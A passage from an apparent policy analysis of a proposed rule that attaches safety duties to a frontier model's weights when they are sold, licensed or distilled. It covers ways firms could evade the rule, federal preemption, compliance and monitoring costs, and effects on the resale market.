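The model-only design legally binds the foreign host, but a home regulator may be unable to inspect its servers or collect a fine. The regulator therefore has to put pressure on those it can reach. A must notify the regulator and check the host before sending the weights, and is liable if it chose badly. The regulator could also forbid businesses at home to buy access from a host that had not accepted the duties, which would stop large customers but do little about individuals.

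Distillation is partly caught because the law covers E, but the regulator may not be able to prove what E did. Since anyone running M must watch for misuse, A and C would at least have to look for accounts that collect answers on a large scale. Publication is partly caught in every column because a regulator can stop B beforehand but can't find most of the people who download M afterwards.

Someone determined to evade the rule would combine routes. Suppose A moves M to B, B distils a smaller model from it, and B sells that model to a foreign firm, which publishes it. The entity-only design covers the first two steps, because B is A's affiliate, but stops covering the model when B sells it. Under the model clauses, the distilled model counts as a derivative, so B has to obtain the foreign firm's acceptance and notify the regulator. If the firm publishes the model anyway, nobody can undo the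 release, but B is liable if a reasonable check would have revealed the plan. B therefore has a reason to check the firm's plans before selling.

The last two columns differ only in the row about retraining, so the company-wide duties add little against these seven routes. The main reason for them is to address dangers that don't involve passing M to anyone, such as sabotage by staff, stolen research, or several models that are dangerous together. The duties also keep A covered if it replaces M with an equally dangerous model that takes less compute to train.

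### What the combined rule would cost

A would be subject to both halves of the rule. It might have to report the same incident several times, because it is both a large developer and M's holder and because the laws of several places may apply. Much of that duplication is avoidable. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both California's Act and the EU's code of practice, which suggests that a large developer can use one document to comply with several sets of rules. A statute should let a company file one report to meet every duty that an incident triggers, and use another jurisdiction's form if it contains the same facts.

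A US federal law might remove the duplication by overriding state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that senators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. No text was public at the time. If such a law placed duties only on developers but overrode state law broadly, California could not extend its own rules to a company that bought M.

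Anthropic has proposed a narrower override of state law. It would cover only the functions that Congress expressly takes over, and it would apply only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Under such an override, a state could probably still bind buyers if Congress had regulated only developers. A drafter who wants duties to follow the model should read the override clause closely, because it could block such duties without mentioning transfers.

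Small modifiers are a harder problem because the sample statute covers any amount of fine-tuning. A two-person company that spent $5,000 adapting M would have to test the result, and the test could cost more than the adaptation. The 10^26 threshold limits how often this would happen. Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6×10^24 FLOP, so people who fine-tune it would have no obligations unless the regulator listed it. For covered models, A could supply a short set of automated tests with the weights, and D could run them and submit the results. Hacker and Holweg would likewise simplify compliance for small firms but leave their liability for harm intact. This balance is sensible because a small firm's version of M can do as much damage as a large firm's.

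Monitoring can be expensive too. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, so a small host that had to match it would pay about $200,000 more for every $1 million it spends on computing. But OpenAI built its system for an unusually capable model, and a host could use cheaper checks for a customer-service assistant that can't run code or reach the internet. The rule should require monitoring in proportion to what the model can do in each service.

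The duties would also lower the price of a used model. Suppose a buyer would pay $500 million for M if it carried no obligations, expects to use it for five years, and would have to spend $20 million a year on security, monitoring and tests to meet the duties. The buyer should then offer at most about $400 million. If A is bankrupt, its creditors bear that loss. But they have no strong claim to the higher price, because the buyer could pay it only by skipping $100 million of spending that would reduce risks to the public.

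A more serious drawback is that fewer companies could buy M. If only the largest developers can meet the security duty, they will face few rival bidders and may end up owning every powerful model put up for sale. The rule can reduce this problem by letting a small buyer own the rights to M while an approved host keeps the weights and performs the duties that go with them. The buyer could still sell products built on M, and would have to meet the security duty itself only if it wanted its own copy of the weights.
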